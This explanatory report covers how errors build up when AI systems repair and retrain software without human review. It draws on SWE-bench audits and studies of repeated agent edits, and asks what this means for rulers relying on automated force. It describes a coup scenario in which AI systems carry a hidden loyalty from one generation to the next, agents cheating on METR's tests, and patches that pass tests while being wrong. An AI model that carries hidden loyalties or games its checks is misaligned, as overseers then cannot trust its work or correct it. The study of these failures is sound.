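# Degradation and error accumulation in automated systems that AI maintains and retrains without human review

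## Self-maintaining systems and the engineers a regime depends on

A self-maintaining system is a computer system in which software finds faults, writes and tests repairs, and retrains models without a person approving the changes. Engineers have automated parts of this work for decades, and since 2025 AI models have taken over much more of it. Automated repair and retraining can introduce errors as well as remove them, and uncaught errors can pass from one version to the next. How fast these errors build up affects how far a government could rely on machines to enforce its orders.

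Rulers have always needed people to carry out their orders, and those people can refuse. A government that wants to clear protesters from a square needs police officers to do it, clerks to keep the files and soldiers in case there are too few police. Any of them can stall, warn the targets or change sides. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a study from the research organisation Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that even dictators rely on others to stay in power, and that this reliance spreads power through society. AI that surpassed the best human experts and could also control robots would end this reliance, since a leader could replace soldiers and officials with systems loyal to one person. That would also remove human reluctance to carry out illegal orders, which they regard as a crucial check on power throughout history.

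The argument holds even if the army is only partly automated, because, as the three authors note, coups have succeeded with a few battalions when those battalions could keep the rest of the army from stepping in. After the seizure of power, they argue, strikes would lose their force once machines did the work, and the new ruler could eventually drop even the allies who had helped. The argument depends on AI far more capable than today's, and the military route also depends on its wide deployment in the armed forces. The authors acknowledge broad disagreement about whether and when such AI will arrive.

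An obvious reply is that automated force (weapons, surveillance and policing systems that act for a state with few or no human enforcers) still needs maintainers, because its software breaks and its models go out of date. Those maintainers could also refuse to work, as technicians under earlier regimes have defected or left. On this view, a ruler who dismisses the soldiers still needs engineers with both the skill to repair the system and the loyalty the ruler requires. The ruler would depend on perhaps a few hundred specialists instead of an army. They would be easier to pay and watch than an army, but much harder to replace.

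Forethought has an answer to this too, because it expects AI to replace AI developers as well. In one of its scenarios, the head of a national AI project gradually replaces the human researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. He then orders those systems to build a hidden loyalty to him into every future model, and each generation passes it to the next. With no human developers left, hardly anyone could notice. The scenario works only if repeated rebuilding without supervision preserves both the loyalty and the system's ability to do everything else it has to do, an engineering assumption that engineers can examine.

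### Two loops of maintenance

Maintaining ordinary software is a loop of five steps: monitor, diagnose, change, test, deploy. Systems that contain a trained model need a further loop to maintain the model: collect data, label it, train, test, deploy. Suppose, for example, that a city connects cameras at its metro ticket gates to a watchlist. Software finds the face in each image. A neural network, a mathematical function with millions of adjustable numbers, converts the face into a list of a few hundred numbers. Another program compares that list with the stored list for every photograph on the watchlist, and if the similarity exceeds a set threshold, the gate locks.

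One morning an update from the camera supplier swaps the red and blue channels of every image at forty stations. Nothing crashes, but the monitoring software records a drop in average similarity scores at those stations and raises an alarm. A repair program compares the forty stations with the others and traces the difference to the update. The fix is a few lines of code that swap the channels back. The program tests it by running small checks with known answers and replaying some of yesterday's footage. It then deploys the new version at one station, waits an hour, and installs it everywhere.

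In most organisations, people check maintenance work at several points. An on-call engineer judges whether a fault or just unusual activity on a public holiday set off an alarm. In code review, a colleague reads the changed lines before they go into the shared code. Someone then approves the release. A self-maintaining system does without all of these people, and gets from alarm to release in minutes instead of days.

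The retraining loop is needed because the world changes even when the code does not. Faces age, people wear scarves in winter, and the city buys new cameras. Drift is a gradual change in the data, the world or the system that makes a model less accurate. The remedy is to retrain the model on recent examples.

To train the network, the engineers collect many pairs of photographs and label each pair with the answer the network should give, either "same person" or "different people". A training program runs the network on a batch of pairs, measures how far its outputs are from the labels, and shifts each of the adjustable numbers slightly in the direction that reduces the gap. After millions of these adjustments, the network's outputs agree with most of the labels, and it may also give good answers for faces outside the collection. To check this, the engineers test it on labelled pairs that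 they kept out of the training.

A label's reliability depends on how it was produced. Ground truth is the correct answer for a case, obtained independently of the model being evaluated. An officer who stops a passenger and checks her fingerprints gets a result close to ground truth. A clerk who glances at two photographs and ticks a box produces a label that is usually right. If the software records its own match as the answer, that label is not ground truth, because it comes from the model being evaluated.

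If the clerks mislabelled 30 of the 1,000 pairs in a test, a perfect model scores 97%, while a model that matches the clerks' labels on every pair, including the wrong ones, scores 100%. A program that keeps whichever version scores higher will install the model that repeats the clerks' mistakes.

People normally check this loop too. Annotators label the footage, an engineer decides what to leave out, and someone reviews a sample of the errors before the new model replaces the old one. Two more checks are easy to overlook because they happen outside the engineering team. A passenger can protest that she is not the woman on the list, and the officer at the gate can see that she is twenty years too young to be her. A regime that removes officers because they might refuse orders also loses a source of ground truth.

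### Errors in the code, in the model and in the test

A code error, such as the colour swap, is an instruction that does something other than what its author intended, and a programmer can point to the line that needs correcting. In a model error, every line does what its author intended but the network still gives the wrong answer. There is no line to correct, so the remedy is better data, a new round of training or a different threshold.

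Model errors are also harder to notice. Suppose 200,000 passengers pass the gates each day and the system wrongly matches one in 10,000, locking the gate on 20 innocent people. If drift raises the rate to one in 1,000, it locks out 200 a day, though no program has crashed or reported a fault. A fall in performance that triggers no alarm is called silent decay.

Errors in the test are different because the test determines which versions go into service. The test photographs may be mislabeled, as in the example of the 1,000 pairs, or they may all come from well-lit stations, so that a model that fails at night still passes. A person who reviews the results may notice the problem. Without that review, the software deploys any version that passes, and every later version has to pass the same faulty test.

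These errors can also be mistaken for one another. The colour swap first appears as a drop in match quality, which looks like drift. An unattended system might respond by retraining the network on the miscoloured images. Scores would recover and the alarm would stop, but the bug would remain. When the supplier corrected the cameras months later, accuracy would fall again for no apparent reason, and the repair log would list the retraining as successful.

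### How much maintenance AI already does

The most detailed figures come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and cover its own software. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, reports that Claude's share of the code merged into the company's codebase was more than 80% in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The count includes lines that reached production and that the company could attribute to Claude. The true share may be higher, because the attribution has gaps and some of the remaining lines were auto-generated rather than typed by a person.

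According to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, Anthropic states in the documents for its stock-market listing that Claude wrote more than 90% of contributions to its codebase in September 2026. It also states that the daily volume of code per engineer from July to September was more than 45 times the 2024 average. The earlier 80% figure and this 90% figure do not establish a clear trend. As Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out, the prospectus does not define a "contribution" or disclose how much of the generated code goes into production without human edits. Anthropic concedes that third parties have not verified several of its operating metrics. It also benefits from high figures because it sells the coding tool.

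Claude now works on parts of the repair loop beyond writing code. Anthropic reports that when a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude access to the machines and very little explanation. In about two hours, Claude isolated the debugging setting responsible, reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. The company estimates the job would have taken a person two to three days. In April 2026, Claude produced more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. A person was involved in both cases, handing over the incident in the first and overseeing the repairs in the second.

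An automated Claude reviewer also reads proposed changes to the code before they merge. Anthropic ran it over past changes and found that it would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on the company's chat service. Human engineers had missed all the bugs behind those incidents, so the reviewer is an improvement, but it would still have missed about two-thirds of them.

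Retraining is becoming automated too. Business Standard reports from the same filing that Claude increasingly generates and processes training data, runs experiments, and automates evaluations and safety audits. One family of models therefore contributes to the data, the training code and the tests, where humans used to exercise independent judgement.

Anthropic has tried to measure how much of this work happens unattended, using a scale developed by the research group Epoch AI. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the levels. At AL3, the AI performs large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At AL5, it would identify a problem, work out what to do, and develop, test and deploy a solution with no human involvement, which closely matches the repair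 loop of a self-maintaining system. Anthropic placed 26% of its AI research and development at AL4 in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, and none of the work it measured at AL5. It based the ratings on internal records such as Slack messages and, as it noted in its September post on the pace of AI development, used its own models to make them.

Human supervision at this scale is thin. Mint reports that about 30,000 AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step work on their own) were active at any one time in August on the company's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checked every action before execution and blocked about one in 47,000. Another system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review and passes about 50 of them, or one in 2,000, to people. Favaro and Clark write that human code review has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic,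 so the company has a steady commercial reason to do less of it. One employee they quote describes days when "everything breaks and I don't understand why".

In the only close outside study so far, METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks on Anthropic's internal data and staff interviews. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's finding that the company's models have been improving at about 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025. METR credits most of the speed-up to AI, but finds that people remain in control and use the models largely as research assistants. It also sees "some signs" that fully autonomous contributions will soon play a larger role. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder whose response appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026),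 says METR does not think AI can yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

This is better evidence than a company's own prospectus, though readers can check little of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. Any such assessment will also go out of date quickly. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published later the same month, reports from METR's tests of public models that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

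None of these figures concerns a police or military system. Anthropic has thousands of employees and a strong commercial reason to notice when its software fails. A ministry that dismissed its engineers because it distrusted them would be running the same kind of loop with far less help available when something went wrong. The laboratory figures are best read as evidence of what AI can do with expert help nearby.

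### What decay would mean for a regime

There are two views of what follows if unattended systems do get worse over time. One is that decay keeps engineers indispensable. Faults accumulate until someone with skill and an independent grasp of the right answers repairs them, so a ruler who wants working machines must keep such people, and they hold some of the power to refuse that soldiers once held. The other is that decay only makes automated force less reliable. Metro gates might lock on 200 innocent passengers a day instead of 20, and the ruler could tolerate this because the errors harm other people. Governments have used error-prone automation against their own citizens before.

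The disagreement depends partly on things engineers can measure, such as how fast errors accumulate and whether software can detect them without ground truth from outside. It also depends on how much error a ruler can tolerate before the machines stop serving the purpose he bought them for, and accuracy in the engineer's sense may be the wrong measure of that. A system that arrests the wrong people can still keep a population afraid, but one that fails to recognise the ruler's own guards, or locks the army out of its vehicles, endangers him.

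## AI repairs that pass the tests and are still wrong

No one reviews a self-maintaining system's repairs before release, so the system relies on tests to decide which repairs to keep. A test is a small program that runs part of the software on a chosen input and compares the result with an expected answer. Tests stop many bad repairs but let others through, and researchers have been measuring how many get through for over a decade.

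### How a program repairs a program

Classic automated program repair begins with a failing test that exposes a fault. The repair program locates the lines most likely to be responsible, generates candidate changes, called patches, runs the tests on each one, and selects a patch that passes. Early tools searched through variants of the faulty code, while most recent ones have a language model write the patches. Martinez and Franch (2026), in *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards*, note that developers usually have no failing test when someone first reports a bug. Many recent tools therefore start by writing one.

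Suppose that each entry on the metro's watchlist has a last day, and that an entry should stay active until the end of that day. The gate software checks this with a short function:

```
def is_active(entry, today):
    return today < entry.last_day
```

The `<` sign is a mistake, because it drops each entry a day early. The software already has a test that an entry is active a week before its last day. A new test checks that an entry is active on the last day itself, and it fails. The repair program generates three replacements for the faulty line:

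```
return today > entry.last_day     # candidate A
return True                       # candidate B
return today <= entry.last_day    # candidate C
```

Candidate A fails both tests. B and C pass both, but only C is the right repair. B keeps every entry active forever, so the gates will keep locking out people whose entries expired years ago, and no alarm will sound. If the program generates B before C and stops at the first patch that passes, it will install B.

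Researchers call a patch plausible if it passes the available tests, and correct if it meets the actual requirement in every situation the software has to handle. An overfitting patch, such as B, is plausible but not correct. A test for the day after an entry expires would have ruled out B, but whoever wrote the test would have needed to think of that case and know the right answer to it. Other untested cases might still remain. As Nafis (2026) writes in *Decided or Open?*, following the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, a test can show that a patch is wrong but never that it is right.

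### Where a test gets its answers

A test oracle is the source of a test's expected answer, such as a value that a programmer wrote down, a trusted version of the program, or a person's judgement. Detecting some faults requires hardly any oracle, since a program should almost never crash or corrupt its own memory. According to *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair*, an audit of 33 studies by Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), one tool that checks only for these faults rejected 321 of 427 overfitting patches. Candidate B would get past such a tool because it never crashes.

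An unattended system could also use its own earlier version as the oracle, by recording the old answers and checking that the new version still gives them. This guards against regressions, where a change breaks something that worked before, but it also preserves the original fault. In the watchlist example, the old version's answer on the last day is "inactive", so the correct repair would fail a test built from that answer.

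Human reviewers are imperfect oracles too. Wu and colleagues describe a study in which 35 professional developers assessed 189 patches, with five judging each one independently. All five agreed on only 118 patches (62%). The developers did not maintain the software and had to infer what it was for. A maintainer who knows that watchlist entries are meant to expire would spot the problem with candidate B at once.

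### How often accepted repairs are wrong

The first systematic evidence dates from 2015, when Zichao Qi and colleagues re-examined patches from early repair tools. According to Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, most of the plausible patches amounted to deleting the feature that contained the fault, as candidate B deletes the expiry check. In the same year, Edward Smith and colleagues repaired small programs using one set of tests and judged the repairs with a second, independently written set. Repairs that had to pass a stronger first set generally did better on the second. Smith's team also found overfitting in patches by novice human programmers.

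Much of the recent evidence comes from SWE-bench, a benchmark of 2,294 real problem reports from 12 open-source Python projects. Each project's developers had already fixed the problems and written tests for the fixes. An AI tool receives a report and the old code, and must write a patch without seeing the tests. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 problems that OpenAI chose with help from experienced developers.

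Wang and colleagues checked all 877 patches from three AI tools that SWE-bench Verified had counted as successes. The benchmark runs only the test files that the developers changed along with their fix, so the researchers first ran every test file in each project and found that 68 patches (7.8%) broke something else. They then had a language model write new tests to reveal differences between each AI patch and the developers' fix, and ran each test 20 times on both versions to screen out random failures. In these tests, 260 patches (29.6%) behaved differently from the developers' fix.

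A difference in behaviour may be harmless, so the researchers examined 77 of the 260 patches by hand. They judged 22 wrong and four right, but could not settle the other 51 because the problem reports did not specify how the software should behave in the disputed case. From this they estimate that about 11% of the accepted patches were wrong, which inflated the tools' success rates by 6.2 percentage points (6.4 in the body of the paper). The estimate counts none of the unsettled patches as wrong, so the true share could be higher. The sample was also small, and the tools solved 53% to 62% of the problems, whereas the best models had passed 80% by early 2026.

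One of the wrong patches removed a symptom and left the cause. SymPy, a mathematics library, does not allow points in the plane to have imaginary coordinates. In one mode it also rejected ordinary points, because the check for an imaginary part always came out positive. The developers corrected the check, whereas the AI patch switched it off in that mode. This stopped the false errors but also let imaginary coordinates through. Half of the 22 wrong patches passed every test the developers wrote.

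This audit was possible only because each problem had a human fix to compare against. Wu and colleagues stress that no such fix exists while a fault is still open, so a self-maintaining system could not check its new repairs this way.

The design of the repair tool matters as well. Ceka, Mitchell and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Automated Program Repair Agents through the Lens of Traceability*, compared two kinds of AI repair tool on the same 500 problems. One kind, which includes a tool called Agentless, follows a fixed sequence of locating the fault, writing patches and checking them. The other, which includes SWE-agent, lets the model decide what to do next. The researchers counted a patch as overfitting if it passed the tool's own test for the problem but failed the benchmark's tests. The rate was 17–26% for SWE-agent and 4–5% for Agentless. (Another passage in the paper gives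 18–30% for SWE-agent.)

Part of this gap may come from how Ceka and colleagues calculated the rate, which is a share of all the problems for which the tool wrote a patch. Agentless's patches passed its own tests less often, so fewer of them could qualify as overfitting. SWE-agent also changed much more code, averaging 102 to 246 lines per patch depending on the model, against about 22 for Agentless and 38 for the human developers. Extra changes can introduce errors, and Wang and colleagues traced eight of their 22 wrong patches to changes that the developers had not made. Ceka and colleagues used models from 2024, so their rates are probably out of date, though the difference between the designs may persist.

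### Tests the repairer has already used

Passing a test is weaker evidence that a patch is correct if the repair program used that test to shape the patch. Wu and colleagues therefore distinguish tests visible during the repair from tests held back until the program had chosen its final patch. They count a test as visible even if the program never read the test's code and learned only whether each patch passed. With enough attempts, pass-or-fail results alone can guide the program to a patch that fits the test.

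In one experiment in their audit, two language models tried to repair problems from a set of 449, using tests that another AI tool had generated from the problem reports. Of the patches that passed the generated tests, 21.8% of those from Claude 3.7 Sonnet (50 of 229) and 33.0% of those from GPT-4o (58 of 176) failed the benchmark's withheld tests. The models then revised their patches in response to the generated tests. The number of patches passing the generated tests rose by 22 for each model, but the number of these that failed the withheld tests rose by 14 for Claude and 13 for GPT-4o. More than half of the net gain was therefore wrong patches, at least by the benchmark's standard.

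If the same model writes both the patch and the test, both can contain the same misreading. Suppose the model takes "valid until 14 March" to mean that the entry expires at the start of that day. It writes code that drops the entry that morning and a test that expects this. The test passes, and rerunning it would not reveal the mistake. A second model might read the rule differently, but Wu and colleagues caution that models from different companies may have learned from the same material and so may share an interpretation.

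A system with no staff could hold some tests back from its repair program. But each time a patch fails one of these tests and the program tries again, the program gains information about that test, so the test gradually stops being hidden. The system would need a supply of new tests with reliable answers, and AI-written tests could share the repair program's misreadings.

### Tests that fail correct repairs

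Tests also reject some correct repairs. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of them.

In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required one particular implementation. For example, one problem was to make a diagram tool show the types of a function's inputs. The tests imported a function named `get_annotation`, which the problem report did not mention, so a working solution with a different function name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the description had left out. One of these problems came from a change that fixed three separate faults, and the tests covered all three although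 the description covered only one.

OpenAI audited 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, choosing ones that its model had struggled with, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. It comes to about 82 problems, or 16% of the 500. OpenAI also found that every leading model it tested could recall details of some problems or their published fixes, which helps on a benchmark but not with repairing a new fault. OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page labels it "Flawed".

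Faults in the system that runs the tests can also cause correct repairs to be recorded as failures. Language models sometimes reproduce a developer's fix exactly, so any failure recorded for such a copy is a testing error. Nafis looked for these copies in an archive of patches for Java programs. For bugs where both GPT-4 and RepairLLaMA had reproduced the developer's fix, the archive listed 33.5% of GPT-4's copies as failures, compared with 2.5% of RepairLLaMA's.

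When a test is wrong, an unattended program that keeps trying until a patch passes will end up with one that fits the test's mistake. Adding stricter tests can make this worse. One team in Wu and colleagues' audit generated extra tests for SWE-bench Verified, then inspected all 500 problems and found that the new tests for 53 of them depended on incidental details of the developers' fixes. The team revised or removed those tests, but doing so relied on people reading them.

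### Passing by cheating

A repair program can also pass by interfering with the scoring, and this happened well before language models. When Qi and colleagues re-ran the early patches in 2015, they found that in repairs to PHP, a programming language, the test setup used the patched version of PHP to help judge the test results. A patch could therefore affect its own verdict without anyone intending to deceive.

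Current AI agents find such loopholes much more readily. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its standard set of software tasks and detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same setup. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR normally counts breaking a task's rules or exploiting loopholes as cheating. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's account before METR could publish it.

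METR tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon, which eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains is the time a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Counting cheating attempts as failures, as METR normally does, gave a horizon of 11.3 hours, while counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. R&D World reports that METR also tried discarding these attempts, which gave 71 hours with a confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. The interval was so wide partly because this removed the data for several of the longest tasks. METR does not consider any of the three estimates robust.

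Such a wide range is awkward for evaluators, but it matters more in a repair loop without human review. METR could produce the lower figure because it looked for cheating and decided what counted as cheating. A loop that checks only whether the tests passed would record every cheated pass as a successful repair and deploy it. Designers could add a cheating detector, but it would miss some cases, and keeping only the patches that escape detection would select for the kinds of cheating the detector misses.

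### How many wrong repairs get through

The share of accepted repairs that are wrong depends on the share of proposed patches that are correct, how often the tests pass a correct patch, and how often they pass a wrong one. Suppose 60% of proposed patches are correct, and the tests pass 95% of the correct ones and 20% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 patches, 600 are correct, of which 570 pass, and 400 are wrong, of which 80 pass. The system installs 650 patches, and 80 of them, or about 12%, are wrong. It also rejects 30 correct ones.

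In general, if *p* is the share of proposed patches that are right, *s* the chance that a right one passes and *f* the chance that a wrong one passes, the wrong share of accepted patches is (1 − *p*)*f* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*). The result for these invented figures is close to the 11% that Wang and colleagues estimated for real tools, but it changes greatly with the difficulty of the work. Here are the results if the tests stay the same and only the quality of the proposed patches changes:

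| Proposed patches that are right | Right patches accepted, per 1,000 proposed | Wrong patches accepted, per 1,000 proposed | Wrong share of accepted patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 855 | 20 | 2% |
| 60% | 570 | 80 | 12% |
| 30% | 285 | 140 | 33% |
| 10% | 95 | 180 | 65% |

The bottom row is plausible. In the tests by Ceka and colleagues, the 2024 tools solved 66–73% of the problems that a person could fix within 15 minutes, but only 5–19% of those that would take one to four hours. Newer models do better, but some faults will always be at the limit of what a repair program can handle. On those faults, tests that work well for routine repairs would accept more wrong patches than right ones.

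Repeated attempts make an automated repair program more likely to install a wrong patch. Suppose a fault is too hard for the program, so every patch it writes is wrong, but each has an independent 20% chance of passing the tests. After ten attempts, the chance that at least one has passed is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. Real attempts are less independent, since a model often repeats the same mistake, but a program that keeps trying until something passes will still install a wrong patch more often than one that stops and calls an engineer. Later repairs then build on code that contains the wrong patches.

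The system cannot work out its error rate from its records. In the first example, it accepts 65% of the patches it writes. It would also accept 65% if only 40% of its patches were right and the tests passed 45% of the wrong ones, but then about 42% of the accepted patches would be wrong instead of 12%. To tell these cases apart, someone has to check whether a sample of accepted patches is correct by some means other than the tests.

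## How defects build up when AI keeps editing its own code

After a self-maintaining system installs a wrong patch, later repairs may remove the error, leave it alone or build on it. Whether errors pile up depends on how many new defects each repair creates and how many of those the system finds.

### Repairs that need repairs

If each repair creates, on average, *r* new defects that need repair, one fault leads to one repair, then *r* more, then *r*², and so on. The total, 1 + *r* + *r*² + …, equals 1/(1 − *r*) when *r* is below 1. One fault leads to 1.25 repairs at *r* = 0.2 and two at *r* = 0.5. When *r* is 1 or more, the total has no limit, because each repair creates at least as much work as it finishes.

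This sum assumes that the system finds every new defect. Suppose *r* is 0.5 but the system notices only half of the new defects. Each repair then triggers only 0.25 further repairs, so one fault leads to 1.33 repairs instead of two. The repair log looks better, but every three original faults leave one undetected defect in the code.

The number of undetected defects grows each week by the number introduced minus the number caught. Suppose the metro software from the earlier examples receives 50 repairs a week and 12% of them are wrong, which adds six defects a week. If checks catch 10% of the undetected defects each week, the total levels off at 60, where the checks catch six a week. If they catch only 2%, the total nears 300 after about three years. If no test or alarm can reveal a certain type of defect, defects of that type accumulate for as long as the system runs.

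Studies of human programmers give an idea of how large *r* is. *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?* (Yin, Yuan and colleagues, 2011) examined fixes to Linux, two other open-source operating systems and a commercial one. At least 14.8% to 24.4% of the sampled fixes for bugs in released versions were incorrect and affected users. For concurrency bugs, which depend on the timing of tasks that run at once, the share was 39%. An incorrect fix leaves the original bug in place or adds a new one. Either way, the code needs another repair, so these shares are rough estimates of *r*. Developers who had never worked on the files before made 27% of the incorrect fixes.

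The chance that a repair introduces a new defect also depends on the state of the code. *Incorrect bug fixes* (2011), a blog post on software maintenance, quotes an estimate by the software-measurement specialist Capers Jones that roughly 7% of repairs contain a new defect. In very complex and poorly structured programs, the figure has exceeded 20%.

| Estimate | *r* | Repairs per original fault |
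|---|---|---|
| Jones, all repairs | 0.07 | 1.08 |
| Jones, complex and poorly structured programs | 0.20 | 1.25 |
| Yin and colleagues, low end | 0.148 | 1.17 |
| Yin and colleagues, high end | 0.244 | 1.32 |
| Yin and colleagues, concurrency bugs | 0.39 | 1.64 |

All of these are well below 1, so human repair work normally comes to an end, but some chains of bugs are long. In *An Empirical Study of Regression Bug Chains in Linux*, Xiao, Zheng and colleagues (2019) collected 1,579 regressions from 57 versions of the Linux kernel and looked for cases where the fix for one regression caused the next. In one chain, a change to how the kernel set up graphics memory made some Intel machines crash. The fix stopped the kernel from detecting the size of that memory on another Intel chipset, and the fix for that caused a third bug.

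The last repair came 290 days after the first report. A graphics developer wrote that he wanted to avoid "a regression fix for a regression fix for a regression fix". Bugs in such chains took 2.4 times as long to fix as isolated ones, and 68% of the chains spanned more than one kernel version.

### Code that gets harder to change

If *r* rises as a program's structure worsens, as Jones's figures suggest, an AI agent that worsens the structure makes its own later repairs riskier. When a change solves an immediate problem but makes later work harder, programmers call the extra work technical debt.

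*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) measures how agents' code changes as they extend it. It contains 36 programming problems divided into 196 checkpoints. At each checkpoint the agent receives a new specification and the code it left at the previous checkpoint, but no record of its earlier reasoning. In one problem, the agent first builds a tool that searches Python files. Later checkpoints add JavaScript and C++, searches by code structure, automatic fixes and three more languages. An agent that ties its first version closely to Python has to rewrite much of it later. The specifications describe only the program's external behavior, and the agent never sees the tests.

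The researchers tracked two properties of the code. Structural erosion is the share of a program's complexity found in functions that are already complex. Each function has a "mass", which is its cyclomatic complexity (the number of separate paths through it, which rises with every branch) multiplied by the square root of its length in lines. Erosion is the mass of all functions with a complexity above 10, divided by the mass of all functions. For example, a 100-line function with a complexity of 20 has a mass of 200. Ten 25-line functions with a complexity of 2 have a mass of 10 each, or 100 together. A program with these 11 functions has an erosion of 200/300, or 67%.

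Verbosity is the share of lines that match any of 137 patterns of needlessly long code or duplicate the structure of code elsewhere in the program.

Across 15 models, erosion rose during a problem in 77% of runs and verbosity in 75.5%. The average number of highly complex functions in a program rose from 3.6 to 23.7. In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 expanded a program's main function from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints. The model wrote a nearly identical pair of branches for each of seven command-line options instead of one helper function for all of them.

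No agent solved any problem from start to finish. The best agent, GPT 5.5, passed every test at 14.8% of checkpoints. Excluding tests from earlier checkpoints raised this to 28.1%, so at about half of the checkpoints where its code met the new requirements, it still failed at least one older test.

For comparison, Orlanski and colleagues sampled up to 30 changes from the history of each of 473 Python projects on GitHub. The agents' code averaged 68% erosion and 44% verbosity, against 34% and 19% for the human projects. Erosion rose in 53% of the human projects, and the typical increase was 0.5 percentage points per sampled change, compared with 2.6 per checkpoint for the agents. These steps are not equivalent, because a checkpoint adds a feature to a small new program, whereas two sampled changes in a mature project may be months apart. The difference in levels is therefore easier to interpret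 than the difference in the rate of increase.

The researchers also tried to prevent the decline with better instructions. One prompt listed bad habits to avoid, and another required a written plan before any code. Both improved the initial code. With the first prompt, erosion was 34% to 58% lower than with the basic prompt, depending on the model, and verbosity was 28% to 36% lower, though the paper's summary puts the initial gain at up to a third. But the code still got worse with each checkpoint at about the same rate as with the basic prompt, except that GPT 5.4's code improved under the first prompt. If erosion kept rising by 2.6 points per checkpoint, it would cancel out an initial reduction of 22 points after about eight checkpoints. The prompts also raised costs by 12% on average and slightly lowered the share of checkpoints that passed every test.

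Erosion and verbosity measure style, so they don't show whether eroded code fails more often. The share of checkpoints that passed the core tests fell from 64.6% to 35.5% over the course of a problem, but later specifications may be harder. To isolate the effect of the inherited code, researchers have to give an agent the same task starting from two different codebases.

### Building on its own work

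Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* with a benchmark called SWE-Maintain. It contains 100 sequences of three real maintenance tasks, taken from the histories of 50 Python projects. An agent attempts each later task twice, once starting from the code that the project's developers wrote for the earlier tasks and once from its own code for those tasks. The task, the agent and the hidden tests stay the same, so the difference in results measures the effect of building on the agent's own work. The researchers combined five coding tools with two models, GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731, and obtained 1,996 pairs of runs.

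On later tasks, agents' success rate was 5.6 percentage points lower when they started from their own code (95% confidence interval 4.1 to 7.2). The gap was 4.0 points on the second task and 7.2 on the third, and all ten combinations of tool and model did worse with their own code. On the first task, where both runs start from identical code, the success rates differed by 1.8 points, which gives an idea of the random variation.

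A maintainer also wants new changes to leave earlier work intact. When the tests from earlier tasks had to pass too, the success rate was 33.6% for work that started from the developers' code and 19.6% for work that started from the agent's own code. No combination kept more than 24% of its sequences fully correct through all three tasks.

Nearly all of this gap came from failures that were already in the code. In 1,349 of the 1,996 later runs (68%), the agent's own code failed tests from an earlier task before the new task began. In 28% of these cases, the agent had produced no valid change for the previous task. In 38%, the code ran but gave wrong results. In 26%, names were missing or functions took different inputs from those the tests expected, which may be partly because the tests were tied to the developers' own design.

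Agents almost never fixed these failures. Only 1.9% of runs that began with one ended with all tests passing, compared with 23.7% of runs that started the same tasks from the developers' code. Part of that difference comes from how success is measured, since an old failure that nobody repairs counts against the new run. But agents that began with a failure also solved the new task 7.6 percentage points less often.

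In one case, the agent had to add a function to a library that reads lists of changes between files, so that the library could accept a list as plain text. The function split the text into lines in a way that dropped the line endings, and it failed the hidden tests. The agent then had to make another part of the library accept text. It copied the faulty splitting from its own code and failed again, but it solved the task when it started from the developers' code.

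In the other 647 runs, the agent's code passed all the earlier tests, and the disadvantage disappeared. Pan and colleagues then excluded the few tasks that the agent's earlier changes had already solved and some that they could not check. In the remaining runs, agents succeeded 57.0% of the time when they started from their own code and 54.3% when they started from the developers' code. The confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.5 points worse to 6.1 points better with the agents' own code. These tasks were easier on average, because agents reached this group only by doing well earlier. But each comparison uses the same task, so difficulty cannot explain why the gap disappeared.

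The paper's results also give a rough estimate of *r* for agents. Starting from the developers' code, which passes every earlier test, agents solved the new task in about 46% of runs, averaged over the ten combinations, and solved it without breaking an earlier test in about 34%. So roughly a quarter of the successful changes broke something that had worked. This is close to the upper end of the range that Yin and colleagues found for human fixes, though they counted only errors that reached users, and the agents' tasks included new features as well as repairs.

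The agents could not see the earlier tests. A real system could keep every old test and run them all after each change without an engineer. According to Pan and colleagues, this would protect later maintenance better than reviewing the style of AI-written code. But some old tests become wrong as a project changes. When a project's developers had deliberately changed a behaviour, the researchers retired the tests for the old version, which they could do because they had the developers' later code. An unattended system would not have that code, so it would have to guess whether a failing test had exposed a fault or gone out of date.

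### Code that passes the same tests

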